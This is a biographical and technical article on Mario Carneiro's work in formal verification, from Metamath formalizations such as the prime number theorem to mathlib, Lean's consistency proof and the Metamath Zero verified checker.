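# Mario Carneiro: from Metamath contributor to Lean developer and verification researcher

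## How did Carneiro come to formal proof, and what did the Metamath work consist of?

Mario Carneiro, known online as digama0, is a logician and programmer who writes mathematics that a computer can check and builds the programs that check it. Anyone who uses such a program to check a proof has to trust the program, and Carneiro has spent much of his career justifying that trust. He began as a volunteer on a system called Metamath.

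An ordinary mathematical proof leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in. In a formal proof, every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a program can check it. People write formal proofs in a proof assistant, which shows them what remains to be proved and fills in some steps. A smaller program, the checker or kernel, determines whether the result is a valid proof. Theorems that pass go into a library, where later proofs can cite them.

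In *Metamath and Metamath Zero* (2023), a set of lecture slides, Carneiro argued that a good proof assistant is big and complex, because people have to work in it, while a good kernel is small and trustworthy. The danger is a soundness bug, which lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. Such bugs differ from random hardware faults. "A buggy program can be wrong 100% of the time," Carneiro wrote in an earlier set of slides, *Mathematics in the Computer* (2021), adding that the number of bugs grows with the length of the program.

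According to the same 2021 slides, Carneiro found Metamath through a random internet search while reading Takeuti and Zaring's textbook *Axiomatic Set Theory* as an undergraduate in mathematics, computer science and physics at Ohio State University. Metamath's contributors had already formalized half the book but had not covered some of the material on cofinality (roughly, how few steps it takes to climb to the top of an infinite ordering), and Carneiro thought that might be a place to help. The slides date this "proof engineering" from 2013. It remained a hobby for some years, including during a job as an Android developer, until Norman Megill, Metamath's creator, suggested submitting something to a conference. Carneiro later met Leonardo de Moura, the author of Lean, at a conference, which led to Jeremy Avigad and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon.

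### How Metamath works

Megill's 1992 design keeps the built-in logic as small as possible. The checker's one basic operation is substitution, which produces a new statement by replacing the variables in a statement already in the file with expressions. Everything else, including the rules of logic, is data in a text file. The main file, set.mm, starts from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and held over 40,000 proofs by February 2023.

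A small example shows the whole mechanism. In *Models for Metamath* (2016), Carneiro lists the rules that set.mm uses for "implies", given below with Latin letters in place of Greek ones:

- ax-1: A → (B → A)
- ax-2: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
- ax-mp, or modus ponens: from A and A → B, conclude B

The goal is p → p. It looks too obvious to need a proof, but it is not on the list, so it needs one. Megill's proof, which the Metamath Proof Explorer's *id1* page dates to September 30, 1992, takes five steps:

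1. In ax-1, put p for A and p for B. The result is p → (p → p).
2. In ax-1, put p for A and (p → p) for B. The result is p → ((p → p) → p).
3. In ax-2, put p for A, (p → p) for B and p for C. The result is (p → ((p → p) → p)) → ((p → (p → p)) → (p → p)).
4. In ax-mp, put the whole of line 2 for A, and (p → (p → p)) → (p → p) for B. Then A → B is exactly line 3, so the conclusion is (p → (p → p)) → (p → p).
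5. In ax-mp, put the whole of line 1 for A and p → p for B. Then A → B is exactly line 4, so the conclusion is p → p.

Nobody would hit on step 2 by instinct, but the checker does not have to find it. It only makes the replacements and compares strings of symbols. (A complete Metamath proof also includes steps that build each substituted formula from grammar rules, which the file states as axioms too.)

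Quantifiers require a restriction on substitution. Set.mm has an axiom that A implies "for all x, A", which is harmless when A has nothing to do with x. But if A were "x = y", the axiom would turn "x = y" into "everything equals y". Axioms of this kind therefore carry a condition that x and A be distinct, and the checker rejects any replacement for A that contains x. Megill's condition is stricter than the usual textbook one, so the checker doesn't have to work out which occurrences of x matter.

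As a result, Carneiro estimates that a Metamath checker can be written in a weekend, and 19 were known by 2023. David A. Wheeler, who keeps a tally of Metamath's best-known theorems, reports that five programs by different people, in five programming languages, routinely check set.mm, so a false theorem would have to get past all five. Checking is also fast. The original checker took about 8 seconds to get through the library. For people writing proofs, the drawbacks are that stored proofs are compressed text nobody can read without a tool, and that Metamath's proof assistants offer less automation than others do.

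### The papers, 2014 to 2016

Arithmetic was one of the things that Metamath's minimal design made difficult. Bertrand's postulate is the theorem that there is always a prime between n and 2n. Paul Erdős's proof uses estimates for every n above 4,000 and covers the rest with a list of primes, ending in 2503 and 4001, in which each is less than twice the one before. However, set.mm had no numerals above 10. Its contributors had defined 2 as 1 + 1, and so on up to 10 as 9 + 1, but had not defined "11".

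*Arithmetic in Metamath, Case Study* (2015) describes Carneiro's solution, which was to write larger numbers in base 4, so that 13 becomes 4·3 + 1. Base 4 needs a multiplication table only up to 9, which the library already had. Carneiro proved the rules for carrying and long multiplication as theorems, then wrote a Mathematica program that turned a calculation into a Metamath proof. Showing that 4001 is prime required products as large as 16 million. Carneiro later found an untranslated Japanese proof by Shigenori Tochiori with sharper estimates, which work from n = 64 onward and make the large primes unnecessary. Carneiro worked through this proof with the help of online Japanese lessons and formalized it. The arithmetic stayed in the library for later use.

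A 2014 talk, "Natural Deductions in the Metamath Proof Language", addressed a more everyday difficulty. Mathematicians constantly assume something, reason under the assumption, and then drop it, but Metamath has no built-in way to do this. Carneiro's approach was to write the current assumptions as the left side of an implication on every line. For instance, a library theorem derives "G implies both A and B" from "G implies A" and "G implies B". The Metamath Proof Explorer's *Deduction Form and Natural Deduction* guide now recommends this as the usual way to do such reasoning in set.mm. This may have had the widest effect of all Carneiro's Metamath work in those years, since it changed how other people wrote their proofs.

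*Conversion of HOL Light proofs into Metamath* (December 2014) sets out a plan for importing theorems in bulk from HOL Light, John Harrison's proof assistant, which uses a different logic in which every expression has a type. Carneiro first wrote the rules of that logic as a Metamath file, hol.mm, and then interpreted each one in set theory, where types become sets and functions become sets of ordered pairs. This also proves that HOL Light's logic is consistent if ZFC is. The paper describes how the conversion software would work, but the software had not yet been written. It mentions that HOL Light had the prime number theorem and set.mm did not. Carneiro added the theorem to set.mm eighteen months later by proving it directly. *Metamath Zero* (2019) describes a transfer out of Metamath, in which a proof of Dirichlet's theorem was moved into Lean.

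In *GCH implies AC, a Metamath Formalization* (2015), Carneiro formalized a theorem by Ernst Specker that connects the generalized continuum hypothesis (GCH) to the axiom of choice (AC). GCH says that no set has a size between that of an infinite set and that of the set of its subsets. AC says, in one version, that every set has a well-ordering, an ordering in which every nonempty subset has a first element. Wacław Sierpiński had proved that GCH implies AC. Specker's sharper result is that if GCH holds for just an infinite set X and the set of X's subsets, then X has a well-ordering.

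Carneiro followed a published proof by Kanamori and Pincus that relies at one point on a "canonical" way of matching any infinite well-ordered set Y with the finite sequences of its elements. This reduces to matching Y with the pairs of its elements by a single rule that works for every Y. The standard construction gives such a rule only for some orderings and requires an arbitrary choice of matching for the rest. The axiom of choice permits infinitely many arbitrary choices, but it is also the proof's conclusion, so a proof that used them would be circular.

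Carneiro's repair, which followed a pointer from Asaf Karagila, uses Cantor normal form. In this form, each ordinal (the type of a well-ordering) is a finite sum of powers of ω, the first infinite ordinal, with whole-number coefficients. Adding the terms in reverse order may change the ordinal but not its size, and the largest term then absorbs the others. This gives an explicit matching between the ordinal and a single power ω^γ. Pairs of elements of ω^γ match ω^(γ·2), which matches (ω²)^γ, and this matches ω^γ through one fixed matching of ω² with ω. The informal text had skipped a step that takes real work, though the theorem was never in doubt.

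*Models for Metamath*, from January 2016, addresses the risk that the axioms in a file are contradictory, which no number of checkers can remove. A model assigns meanings under which every axiom is true. Whatever follows from the axioms is then true in the model too, so a statement that is false there has no proof. Carneiro defined models for any Metamath file and gave a toy case showing that set.mm's third axiom for basic logic, (¬A → ¬B) → (B → A), does not follow from the first two. If "not" always yields "true", the first two axioms and modus ponens still hold because they do not mention "not", but the third axiom is false when A is false and B is true.

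The main result is that if ZFC has a model, so does set.mm. Megill's axioms for logic look unlike the usual textbook ones, and the result shows that their unusual form introduces no contradiction. The proof is an ordinary written one and assumes that set.mm's grammar is unambiguous.

In the largest of these projects, the same spring, Carneiro formalized Dirichlet's theorem and the prime number theorem. By Dirichlet's theorem, a sequence such as 3, 13, 23, 33, …, whose starting point and step share no factor greater than 1, contains infinitely many primes. By the prime number theorem, the ratio of the number of primes below x to x/log x tends to 1 as x grows. According to *Formalization of the prime number theorem and Dirichlet's theorem* (2016), Carneiro worked on both together from April 7, finishing Dirichlet's theorem on May 12 and the prime number theorem on June 1.

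The original proof of the prime number theorem uses complex analysis that set.mm did not yet contain, so Carneiro took Atle Selberg's "elementary" route of 1949. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and zero otherwise, and let ψ(x) be the sum of Λ(n) for n up to x. The theorem is equivalent to saying that the error R(x) = ψ(x) − x becomes negligible compared with x. The key is Selberg's formula:

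Σ Λ(n) log n (over n ≤ x) + Σ Λ(u)Λ(v) (over uv ≤ x) = 2x log x + O(x)

Here O(x) stands for an error of at most a constant times x. Suppose the size of R(x) is eventually at most ax. The formula, combined with better bounds on short intervals, improves this bound to (a − ca³)x for a fixed constant c. Repeating the step drives the coefficient of x to zero.

Avigad and colleagues had formalized the same proof of the prime number theorem in the Isabelle proof assistant in 2004. The project took four people a year, with most of the work done in one summer. Carneiro did it alone in five weeks. He took two weeks to formalize Dirichlet's theorem, which Harrison had formalized in HOL Light in five days. Carneiro warned against reading much into such comparisons. His compressed proofs were about 20 times as long as the textbook text for Dirichlet's theorem and 8 times as long for the prime number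 theorem, while the earlier formalizations were less than 5 times as long. But Metamath checked each of his proofs in under a quarter of a second, while the other systems took minutes, because Metamath stores finished proofs and the other systems store instructions for finding them.

### The list of 100 theorems

Both results count toward *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk's page tracking which of 100 well-known theorems people have formalized, and in which systems. Wiedijk calls the list "rather arbitrary" and most of its theorems elementary, but people use it to compare proof assistants. Wheeler writes that nobody made a significant effort on it in Metamath until 2014. Carneiro then proved thirteen of the theorems between June 29 and September 24, 2014, including the fundamental theorem of algebra and the fundamental theorem of calculus. In December 2016, with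 42 still missing, Carneiro asked which were achievable in the mailing-list thread *Metamath 100... would love to see more* (2016). L'Hôpital's rule and Taylor's theorem followed within a month.

Carneiro's 2021 slides give a personal total of 37 theorems from Wiedijk's list, and that total has not changed. Wheeler's tally has 36 theorems under Carneiro's name, the latest from 2019, plus a revision of Megill's proof that the rational numbers are countable. These 37 are half of Metamath's 74. Metamath ranked third among proof assistants in April 2020 and is fifth on Wiedijk's page as of November 2026, behind Lean, HOL Light, Isabelle and Rocq. Every theorem on the list now has a formal proof in at least one system.

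### Tools

Carneiro wrote many of these proofs in mmj2, a Metamath proof editor written in Java. Mel O'Cat and Carneiro developed the editor, and Carneiro later became its maintainer. The user states a theorem and applies results from the library. The editor lists what remains to be shown, proves some of it automatically, and at the end produces the compressed text to paste into set.mm. In 2023, mmj2 was one of the two main Metamath proof assistants.

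In *Automated Theorem Proving for Metamath* (2023), Carneiro, Chad Brown and Josef Urban addressed the lack of automation by translating set.mm into the standard input formats of automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs on their own. The best of these proved 68% of the library's theorems when given exactly the earlier results that the human author had used. This was considerable help, because someone proving a new theorem must pick those results from tens of thousands of candidates.

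The team therefore added a component that predicts which earlier results are relevant, and another that converts the prover's proofs back into Metamath. Together these make a "hammer", a tool that tries to prove small goals automatically. Isabelle had had one since the 2000s, and this was the first for Metamath. The released program, *mm-hammer*, runs the provers Vampire and Prover9 and outputs an ordinary Metamath proof. The usual checkers then verify that proof, so a bug in Vampire cannot put a false theorem into the library.

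## What was Carneiro's part in Lean and mathlib?

Carneiro met de Moura at a conference in July 2015, about two years after de Moura started Lean. In *The Making of Lean* (2025), a set of lecture slides, de Moura reproduces a message sent to Jeremy Avigad at the time. It describes Carneiro as a bright student working on Metamath whom it would be great to "convert" to Lean. Avigad, a logician at Carnegie Mellon University, was Lean's first user and became Carneiro's doctoral adviser in the philosophy department. Carneiro was a graduate student there by 2017. In *Metamath Zero dissertation defense* (2022), he announced that he would defend his dissertation, for a doctorate in pure and applied logic, on June 13, 2022.

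### Writing a proof in Lean

In Lean, the user states a theorem and then applies tactics, small programs that replace the current goal with simpler ones. Proving p → p took five substitutions in Metamath but takes two tactics in Lean. The first, "intro h", assumes p, names the assumption h and leaves p as the goal. The second, "exact h", proves that goal using h. Other tactics do much more, such as "simp", which simplifies expressions using equations from the library, and "linarith", which proves facts of linear arithmetic.

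In 2021, Carneiro judged Lean generally better suited to mathematicians than Metamath. It had a great user experience and support from Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon. But Metamath's library compiled about 1,000 times faster than Lean's, which stores tactics rather than finished proofs.

Lean's kernel checks every proof that a tactic produces, but Carneiro noted that there was "essentially only one Lean verifier", whereas Metamath had many. Other programs could hardly read Lean files, but Lean could export proofs in another format that a few alternative checkers could read.

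### The founding of mathlib

Until 2017, much of Lean's mathematics was in the same repository as Lean itself. De Moura says the decision to separate them came at the end of Big Proof, a research meeting where he had presented Lean 3. He compares Lean's development to a cathedral and mathlib's to a bazaar, and recalls "many heated exchanges" with Carneiro in this period.

According to *The Lean Mathematical Library* (mathlib Community, 2020), Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl, both then at Carnegie Mellon, led mathlib at first. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Hales writes that Carneiro, working with Hölzl, started mathlib from existing parts of Lean's core library. Neither account separates Carneiro's work from Hölzl's.

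In *How old is mathlib?* (2019), a discussion that Yury Kudryashov opened on Lean's chat forum, Avigad explained that mathlib began as a combination of parts of the core library and an earlier project called library_dev. Most of that material came from Lean 2, and some went back to the first version of Lean. Avigad added that Carneiro "rewrote a lot" after taking over, but that much of the older work survived, including the basic algebraic structures, sets, lists and integers. So it is fair to call Carneiro a founder of mathlib, although some of its code predates his work on it.

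Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who joined in 2017, recalled in the same discussion that the library didn't even have complex numbers yet. People other than Carneiro did most of the work of expanding it. Over the next two years it grew from 15,000 to 140,000 lines, with 11 maintainers. By October 2026, Hales counted nearly 300,000 theorems, more than 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines, from over 700 contributors.

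### Exponentiation as a polynomial equation

Carneiro's own additions included the last step in the solution of Hilbert's tenth problem. In 1900, David Hilbert asked for an algorithm that determines whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution. No such algorithm exists, because polynomial equations can encode the running of any computer program, so the algorithm would also determine which programs halt, which no algorithm can do. Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson proved much of this. Yuri Matiyasevich supplied the last step in 1970, a polynomial equation in x, y, w and some extra unknowns that has a solution exactly when w = x^y.

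Carneiro (2018) formalized this piece in *A Lean formalization of Matiyasevič's Theorem*, following a later exposition by Davis. The proof uses Pell's equation, x² − dy² = 1. For d = 3, its solutions in natural numbers begin (1, 0), (2, 1), (7, 4), (26, 15), and they are the coefficients in the powers of 2 + √3. For example, (2 + √3)² = 7 + 4√3 gives (7, 4). The variables appear only as squares, but the solutions grow exponentially, which makes it possible to express x^y using polynomial equations.

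The proof depends on there being no other solutions. Suppose another solution, written as x + y√3, lay between two consecutive powers of 2 + √3. Dividing it by the lower power would give a solution w = s + t√3 between 1 and 2 + √3. The inverse of w is s − t√3, so w minus its inverse is 2t√3. That difference would have to lie strictly between 0 and 2√3, so t would lie strictly between 0 and 1, which is impossible because t is an integer.

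The harder task is to express "(x, y) is the nth solution" when n is also a variable. Davis's proof uses three Pell equations linked by conditions on divisibility and remainders. On paper, a reader can see that polynomial equations can express all these conditions. Carneiro warned that such "proof by inspection" is among the worst cases of a formal proof growing longer than the informal one.

Lean requires a proof that each condition can be rewritten as a polynomial equation. "x divides y" becomes xk − y = 0, with a new unknown k. "p = 0 and q = 0" becomes p² + q² = 0, and "p = 0 or q = 0" becomes pq = 0. Carneiro proved a general theorem for each construction so that he could build the final proof piece by piece from the formula. Mathlib had no square root for real numbers yet, so he defined the numbers s + t√d as pairs of integers with their own arithmetic and ordering.

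This was one step of the solution to Hilbert's problem, the last to be proved. Other researchers have formalized the complete theorem in Coq (now Rocq), Mizar and Isabelle, according to *A Formal Proof of Complexity Bounds on Diophantine Equations* (2025).

### Programs that may never halt

The same year, Carneiro (2018) formalized the theory behind the halting problem in *Formalizing computability theory via partial recursive functions*. He started from partial recursive functions instead of the usual Turing machines, which require a lot of tedious encoding. Partial recursive functions combine a few basic operations on natural numbers through composition, recursion and an open-ended search for the least number that passes a test. If the search never ends, the function has no value.

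Lean accepts only computations that terminate, so Carneiro represented a possibly missing value by pairing the statement that the value exists with a function that turns a proof of this statement into the value. Lean can then run a program once someone has proved that it halts.

Lists, pairs and programs also need to be encoded as numbers, and a bad encoding can invalidate the theory's results. If halting programs had even numbers and all others had odd ones, the halting problem would be trivial. Carneiro used type classes, Lean's mechanism for looking up the standard structure on a type, so that every theorem uses the same simple encoding.

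The central result is a universal function, which takes the code of any program and runs it. Carneiro first defined an interpreter that takes a limit k and always stops, returning either an answer or "none". The universal function runs this interpreter with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it returns an answer.

This also solved a problem with "if". The usual definition by recursion computes the zero case first, so it hangs when that case never ends, even if the program needs the other one. With a universal function, a program can choose between two *codes*, which are numbers, and run only the one it chose.

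Rice's theorem follows, which says that no program can decide whether other programs compute a function with a given property, unless all computable functions have the property or none do. Suppose such a decider existed for a property that f has and g lacks, where both functions are computable. By a fixed-point theorem, there is a program that applies the decider to its own code, then computes g if the answer is yes and f if it is no, so the decider is wrong either way. "Halts on input 0" is a property that some computable functions have and others lack, so the halting problem is undecidable. The development took about 3,300 lines. Researchers had already formalized much of this theory in other systems, but not in Lean.

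### New data types

In *Data Types as Quotients of Polynomial Functors* (2019), Avigad, Carneiro and Simon Hudon gave a general way to construct data types in a proof assistant. A polynomial functor describes a container by its shape and its slots. For example, a list's shape is its length n, and it has n slots to fill. A quotient treats some containers as equal. Treating lists that differ only in order as equal, for instance, produces unordered collections.

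These constructions are difficult to handle because they can be nested. A tree might have an unordered collection of subtrees at each node, or continue forever. The three authors showed that one description covers arbitrary nestings of finite types, potentially infinite types and quotients, so users don't need a new construction for each combination. The first part of this work entered mathlib with *feat(data/qpf): compositional data type framework for inductive / coinductive types*, which included a tool for defining potentially infinite types but left nested types for later.

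### The move to Lean 4

De Moura began planning Lean 4 in 2018 and rewrote most of the system in Lean itself. Mathlib was written for Lean 3. Daniel Selsam, then at Microsoft Research, needed the library for a project to build an AI that could compete in the International Mathematical Olympiad, so he started MathPort, a program for translating mathlib to Lean 4. Carneiro worked on MathPort as an intern.

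MathPort could not help with mathlib's tactics, which are programs that work with Lean's internals, so people had to port them. De Moura says he hired Carneiro and Kim Morrison to do this in 2022, after making peace with the mathlib community. The work was essential because mathlib's proofs depend on its tactics. In August 2022, many people still doubted that the port would succeed.

In February 2023, Carneiro listed himself as a maintainer of both the Lean 3 and Lean 4 versions of mathlib. His GitHub profile, digama0, now describes the Lean 3 version as obsolete and directs users to mathlib4.

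### Empty hexagons

Marijn Heule and Manfred Scheucher used a computer search to show that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. They wrote a logical formula that could be satisfied if a counterexample existed, then used a SAT solver (a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula) to show that it had no solution. Researchers already had reliable ways to check the solver's work, but Heule and Scheucher had only sketched the link between the geometry and the formula.

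Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and colleagues proved that link in Lean in *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number* (2024). The six authors, who included Carneiro and Heule, were all at Carnegie Mellon and did not record who did which part. The project took about 300 hours of work over three months and produced 4,700 lines.

The formula uses true-or-false variables instead of coordinates. For any three points p, q and r, a variable records whether the turn from p through q to r is clockwise or counterclockwise. The team proved that these turns determine whether a set contains an empty hexagon. They then proved that any 30 points without an empty hexagon would give values that satisfy the formula. They also corrected a small error in the original argument for assuming that the points are in a standard arrangement.

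A program written in Lean produced the formula. The team split the search into 312,418 parts and ran them on a supercomputer, which took 25,876.5 hours of processor time. Cake_lpr, a checker with its own correctness proof, verified each part's result as it came in, so the team didn't have to store the huge proofs. The team then added the statement that the formula has no solution to Lean as an axiom.

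Lean's kernel therefore checked the geometry but not the search. Someone who accepts the theorem also has to trust that cake_lpr's result is correct and that it concerns the formula Lean produced. The authors were confident in the theorem but acknowledged that this connection could be improved.

They also adapted the formula to prove that any 17 points, no three on a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon, which may have other points inside. The author who made the change did not understand that part of the proof, but trusted it because the kernel had checked every step.

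### Gluing categories together

In *Formalizing colimits in Cat* (2025), Carneiro and Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, gave the first formal proof that Cat has all small colimits. The proof supplied a basic result that mathlib lacked. A category consists of objects and arrows that compose, and Cat is the category whose objects are themselves categories. A colimit glues objects together according to a diagram.

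Gluing categories can create new arrows. If a category has two objects and one arrow between them, gluing the objects together turns the arrow into a loop. One can follow the loop any number of times, so the result has an arrow for every natural number.

To avoid constructing all these arrows directly, Carneiro and Riehl turned each category into a simplicial set, a structure made of points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. Simplicial sets are easy to glue together, one dimension at a time. A second construction turns the result back into a category, and the main work was proving that the two constructions fit together in the required way.

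Equality caused much of the trouble. If B and B′ are equal only by a theorem, Lean does not accept an arrow from A to B as an arrow from A to B′. The user can convert it, but the conversions accumulate in later expressions. Where they could, Carneiro and Riehl turned the equality into an arrow from B to B′ and composed with it, so the ordinary rules for arrows applied.

Another step required them to check a condition for 31 maps. Joël Riou, who reviewed the code for mathlib, suggested a way to reduce these to eight. The review took five and a half months, after which the whole formalization became part of mathlib.

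## What did the doctoral research show about trusting a proof checker?

Everything in mathlib depends on Lean's kernel, which could fail in two ways. Lean's rules might be contradictory, in which case even a perfect kernel would accept proofs of false statements. Or a bug might keep the kernel from following the rules, even if they are sound. Carneiro studied the rules in his 2019 master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon, "The Type Theory of Lean". Three years later, in his doctoral dissertation, he studied the problem of bugs.

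### Is Lean's logic consistent?

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Any proof that Lean is consistent therefore has to assume something Lean cannot prove. Carneiro took that assumption from set theory. In the lecture slides *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) restates his theorem that Lean is consistent if, for every n, ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals is consistent.

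An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size, larger than that of the natural numbers, that can't be reached by collecting all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. The sets built below such a cardinal satisfy all the axioms of ZFC on their own. If ZFC could prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists, it would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out, as *The Principles of Probability* (2025) explains. The existence of each inaccessible cardinal therefore has to be assumed in addition to the axioms of ZFC.

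Lean needs these cardinals because its types belong to larger types, called universes. If a universe contained itself, every statement would be provable. Lean therefore has an endless sequence of universes, U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on, each a member of the next. U₀ contains statements, and U₁ contains ordinary types such as the natural numbers.

Carneiro's proof interprets each type as a set and each term as a member of that set. The type of functions from α to β becomes a set of functions. A false statement becomes the empty set, and a true one becomes a set with a single member, because Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal. For example, p → p becomes the one-member set whether p is true or false. Each universe above U₀ has to be a set large enough to contain every type Lean can build from types already in it. The sets below an inaccessible cardinal have this property, so the proof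 uses one inaccessible cardinal for each of these universes.

Carneiro then showed that Lean's rules respect this interpretation. If they give a term the type α, the term's set is a member of α's set. A proof of "false" would have to be a member of the empty set, so there is none. Each proof is finite and mentions only finitely many universes, so the theorem needs only finitely many inaccessible cardinals at a time. The argument relied on the claim that a term has essentially only one type. Carneiro later found a gap in the proof of this claim, but says the consistency theorem can be proved another way.

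The theorem covers more proofs than the kernel accepts. In Lean, a term of type α also has type β if the rules make α and β equal. No algorithm can decide every such equality, because the answer can depend on whether a given Turing machine halts. The kernel uses a test that misses some equalities but, if programmed correctly, never reports a false one. The kernel may therefore reject a valid proof. Carneiro calls this extremely rare, and users can get around it by writing out an intermediate step.

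### From consistency to true theorems

A consistent system can still prove false theorems. If ZFC is consistent, it stays consistent when one adds the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", although that axiom is then false. Because proofs can be encoded as numbers, the axiom is a false statement about whole numbers. In principle, Lean could likewise be consistent and still prove something false about arithmetic.

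In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) ruled this out for anyone who accepts the inaccessible cardinals. They consider whether a mathematician should believe a Lean proof that for every a there is a b such that neither a + b nor a + b + 2 has the form (c + 2)(d + 2). Numbers of that form are the products of two numbers greater than 1, so the statement is the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2.

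Bresolin and Mamino proved that Lean can prove any given statement about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers exactly when ZFC can prove it with some finite number of inaccessible cardinals. To get from Lean to set theory, they used Carneiro's model, in which Lean's natural numbers become a copy of the usual ones, with the same addition and multiplication. If Lean proves a statement, the set that represents it in the model has a member, and ZFC can use this to prove the statement. For the other direction, they used Benjamin Werner's 1997 construction of a model of set theory inside type theory, and checked in Lean that the model's natural numbers match Lean's own.

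The result covers a lot of mathematics, because sets of natural numbers can encode real numbers and individual continuous functions. It does not cover statements about all functions from the real numbers to the real numbers.

*CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026), which cites Carneiro's thesis, continues work on Werner's direction. It proves that set theory without the axiom of choice is consistent, using a type theory that also lacks choice but in which every statement is true or false.

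### Can a checker prove itself correct?

None of this would reveal a bug in the kernel. In *x86 verification from scratch*, Carneiro (2019) argued that any software verification tool "worth its salt" should be able to prove itself correct, and listed Lean, Coq and Isabelle among the systems not designed with such a proof in mind. In the 2021 slides, he dismissed the idea of using Lean to prove Lean correct: "Nope, way too complicated". His solution at the time was to design a new system, Metamath Zero (MM0), around the proof. The later Lean4Lean project attempts something close to proving Lean correct in Lean.

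The goal is implementation correctness. A checker is correct for a theory, such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the natural numbers), if every statement it accepts follows from that theory. This has to hold whatever proof the checker is given, including a file that someone wrote to exploit a bug in it. A program that rejects everything also meets this definition, so we also need to see the checker accept useful theorems.

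The bootstrapping argument shows how one checker can establish the correctness of another:

1. Suppose that V is correct.
2. V accepts a proof, from Peano arithmetic, that a checker W is correct.
3. Since V is correct, the statement "W is correct" really does follow from Peano arithmetic.
4. If what Peano arithmetic proves is true, then W is correct.

W can be V itself, in which case V checks a proof of its own correctness. Gödel's theorem doesn't forbid this, because it concerns consistency, and V's correctness means only that whatever V accepts follows from T, not that T is consistent. If T were contradictory, every statement would follow from it, so V would be correct whatever it accepted. The trust in Peano arithmetic comes from outside, in step 4.

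The argument is still circular, because step 1 assumes the conclusion. A broken checker that accepted every file would also accept a proof of its own correctness. In the dissertation, *Metamath Zero*, Carneiro compares such a proof on its own to a suspect vouching for their own honesty. The proof becomes useful when a person has also read the checker's code, since people and programs tend to make different mistakes. But people can carefully read only a short program, so the checker has to be small. A separately written checker can also help, because it is unlikely to share the same bug.

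Carneiro also had to decide how far down the proof should go. A proof about source code leaves the compiler unverified, while a proof about a chip's circuits applies only to that chip, and manufacturers keep most chip designs secret. The 2019 paper *Metamath Zero* targets machine code for ordinary Intel-compatible processors running Linux. The checker runs as a separate program, so a bug in the much larger proof assistant cannot corrupt its memory.

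### The statement and the proof

MM0 keeps the statement of a theorem and its proof in separate files. The .mm0 file is readable text that contains the axioms, the definitions and the theorem to prove. The .mmb file is binary and contains the proof. A reader has to understand and trust the .mm0 file but never has to look at the .mmb file.

Carneiro's 2021 example is a complete .mm0 file for Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It fits on four slides:

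- The rules for "implies" and "not" come first, including the ax-1, ax-2 and modus ponens of Metamath.
- Next are the rules for "for all" and "equals".
- Peano's axioms follow, with the equations that define addition and multiplication.
- The file then defines 1, 2, "less than", "divides" and "prime". A number p is prime if 1 < p and every x that divides p is either 1 or p.
- The last line is the conjecture: if 2 < n and 2 divides n, then there are primes p and q with n = p + q.

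If the checker is correct and accepts any .mmb file for this .mm0 file, then Goldbach's conjecture follows from Peano's axioms. The reader has to check that the .mm0 file states the right theorem. Without the condition 1 < p, for example, 1 would count as a prime, and the checker would accept proofs of a weaker statement.

This arrangement would allow someone to publish a .mm0 file as a challenge and accept .mmb proof files from strangers, even hostile ones. The proof may introduce its own definitions and intermediate theorems, but it cannot add axioms. Metamath cannot make this distinction because a new definition in Metamath is another axiom. Letting the proof introduce its own definitions also keeps the statement short. Stating Fermat's Last Theorem requires only the natural numbers and exponentiation, not the advanced mathematics used in the proof.

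MM0 also fixes a weakness in Metamath, which compares formulas as strings of symbols and so relies on careful use of parentheses. The dissertation shows how leaving them out could lead to a contradiction. Let F be a false statement. Then ax-1 gives F → ((F → F) → F), which is true. Without parentheses, this becomes F → F → F → F, which can also be read as (F → (F → F)) → F. Another use of ax-1 gives F → (F → F), and modus ponens then proves F. Set.mm avoids this contradiction because it has the necessary parentheses. MM0 rules it out by storing each formula as a tree, which records how the parts are grouped.

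The .mmb format spells out every step, so the checker never has to search for anything. Each expression appears only once in memory, so the checker can compare two expressions by comparing their addresses. In 2021, the checker was about 2,000 lines of C and verified the roughly 30,000 proofs then in set.mm in 200 milliseconds, while the original Metamath checker took 8 seconds.

Carneiro noted that this was 10,000 times faster than Lean but called the comparison "incredibly unfair". Lean also has to run its tactics. Even the comparison with Metamath favours MM0, because converting set.mm to the new format adds information and rearranges the proofs for faster checking.

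### Producing the proofs

People write MM0 proofs in the proof assistant Metamath One (MM1), which gives feedback as they type and lets them write tactics. MM1 turns the result into an .mmb file. Nobody has to verify MM1, because the checker will reject any invalid proof MM1 produces.

Much of Carneiro's MM1 library is groundwork for reasoning about programs. He used base 16 for arithmetic, whereas he had used base 4 in Metamath. Adding single digits in base 16 requires a table of 256 facts, but MM1 could generate these automatically. The arithmetic file adds 1,129 theorems, and Carneiro wrote out only 138 of them individually.

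The third component is Metamath C (MMC), a programming language with a compiler. The programmer writes the code, a description of what it should do, and a proof that it does. The compiler then produces machine code and an MM0 proof about its exact bytes. In outline, the proof shows that the program will stop when a processor runs those bytes, and that the promised result is true if the program reports success.

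The compiler doesn't have to be free of bugs, because the checker verifies the proof that comes with each program. This saves a lot of work. For example, a compiler has to decide which values to keep in registers, the processor's few fast storage slots. Checking a particular assignment is much easier than proving that a method always produces a correct one.

These proofs rely on Carneiro's formal description of the processor, which covers about 89 of the roughly 1,500 kinds of instructions in the full Intel set. The description treats any other instruction as an error, so no proof can depend on what that instruction does.

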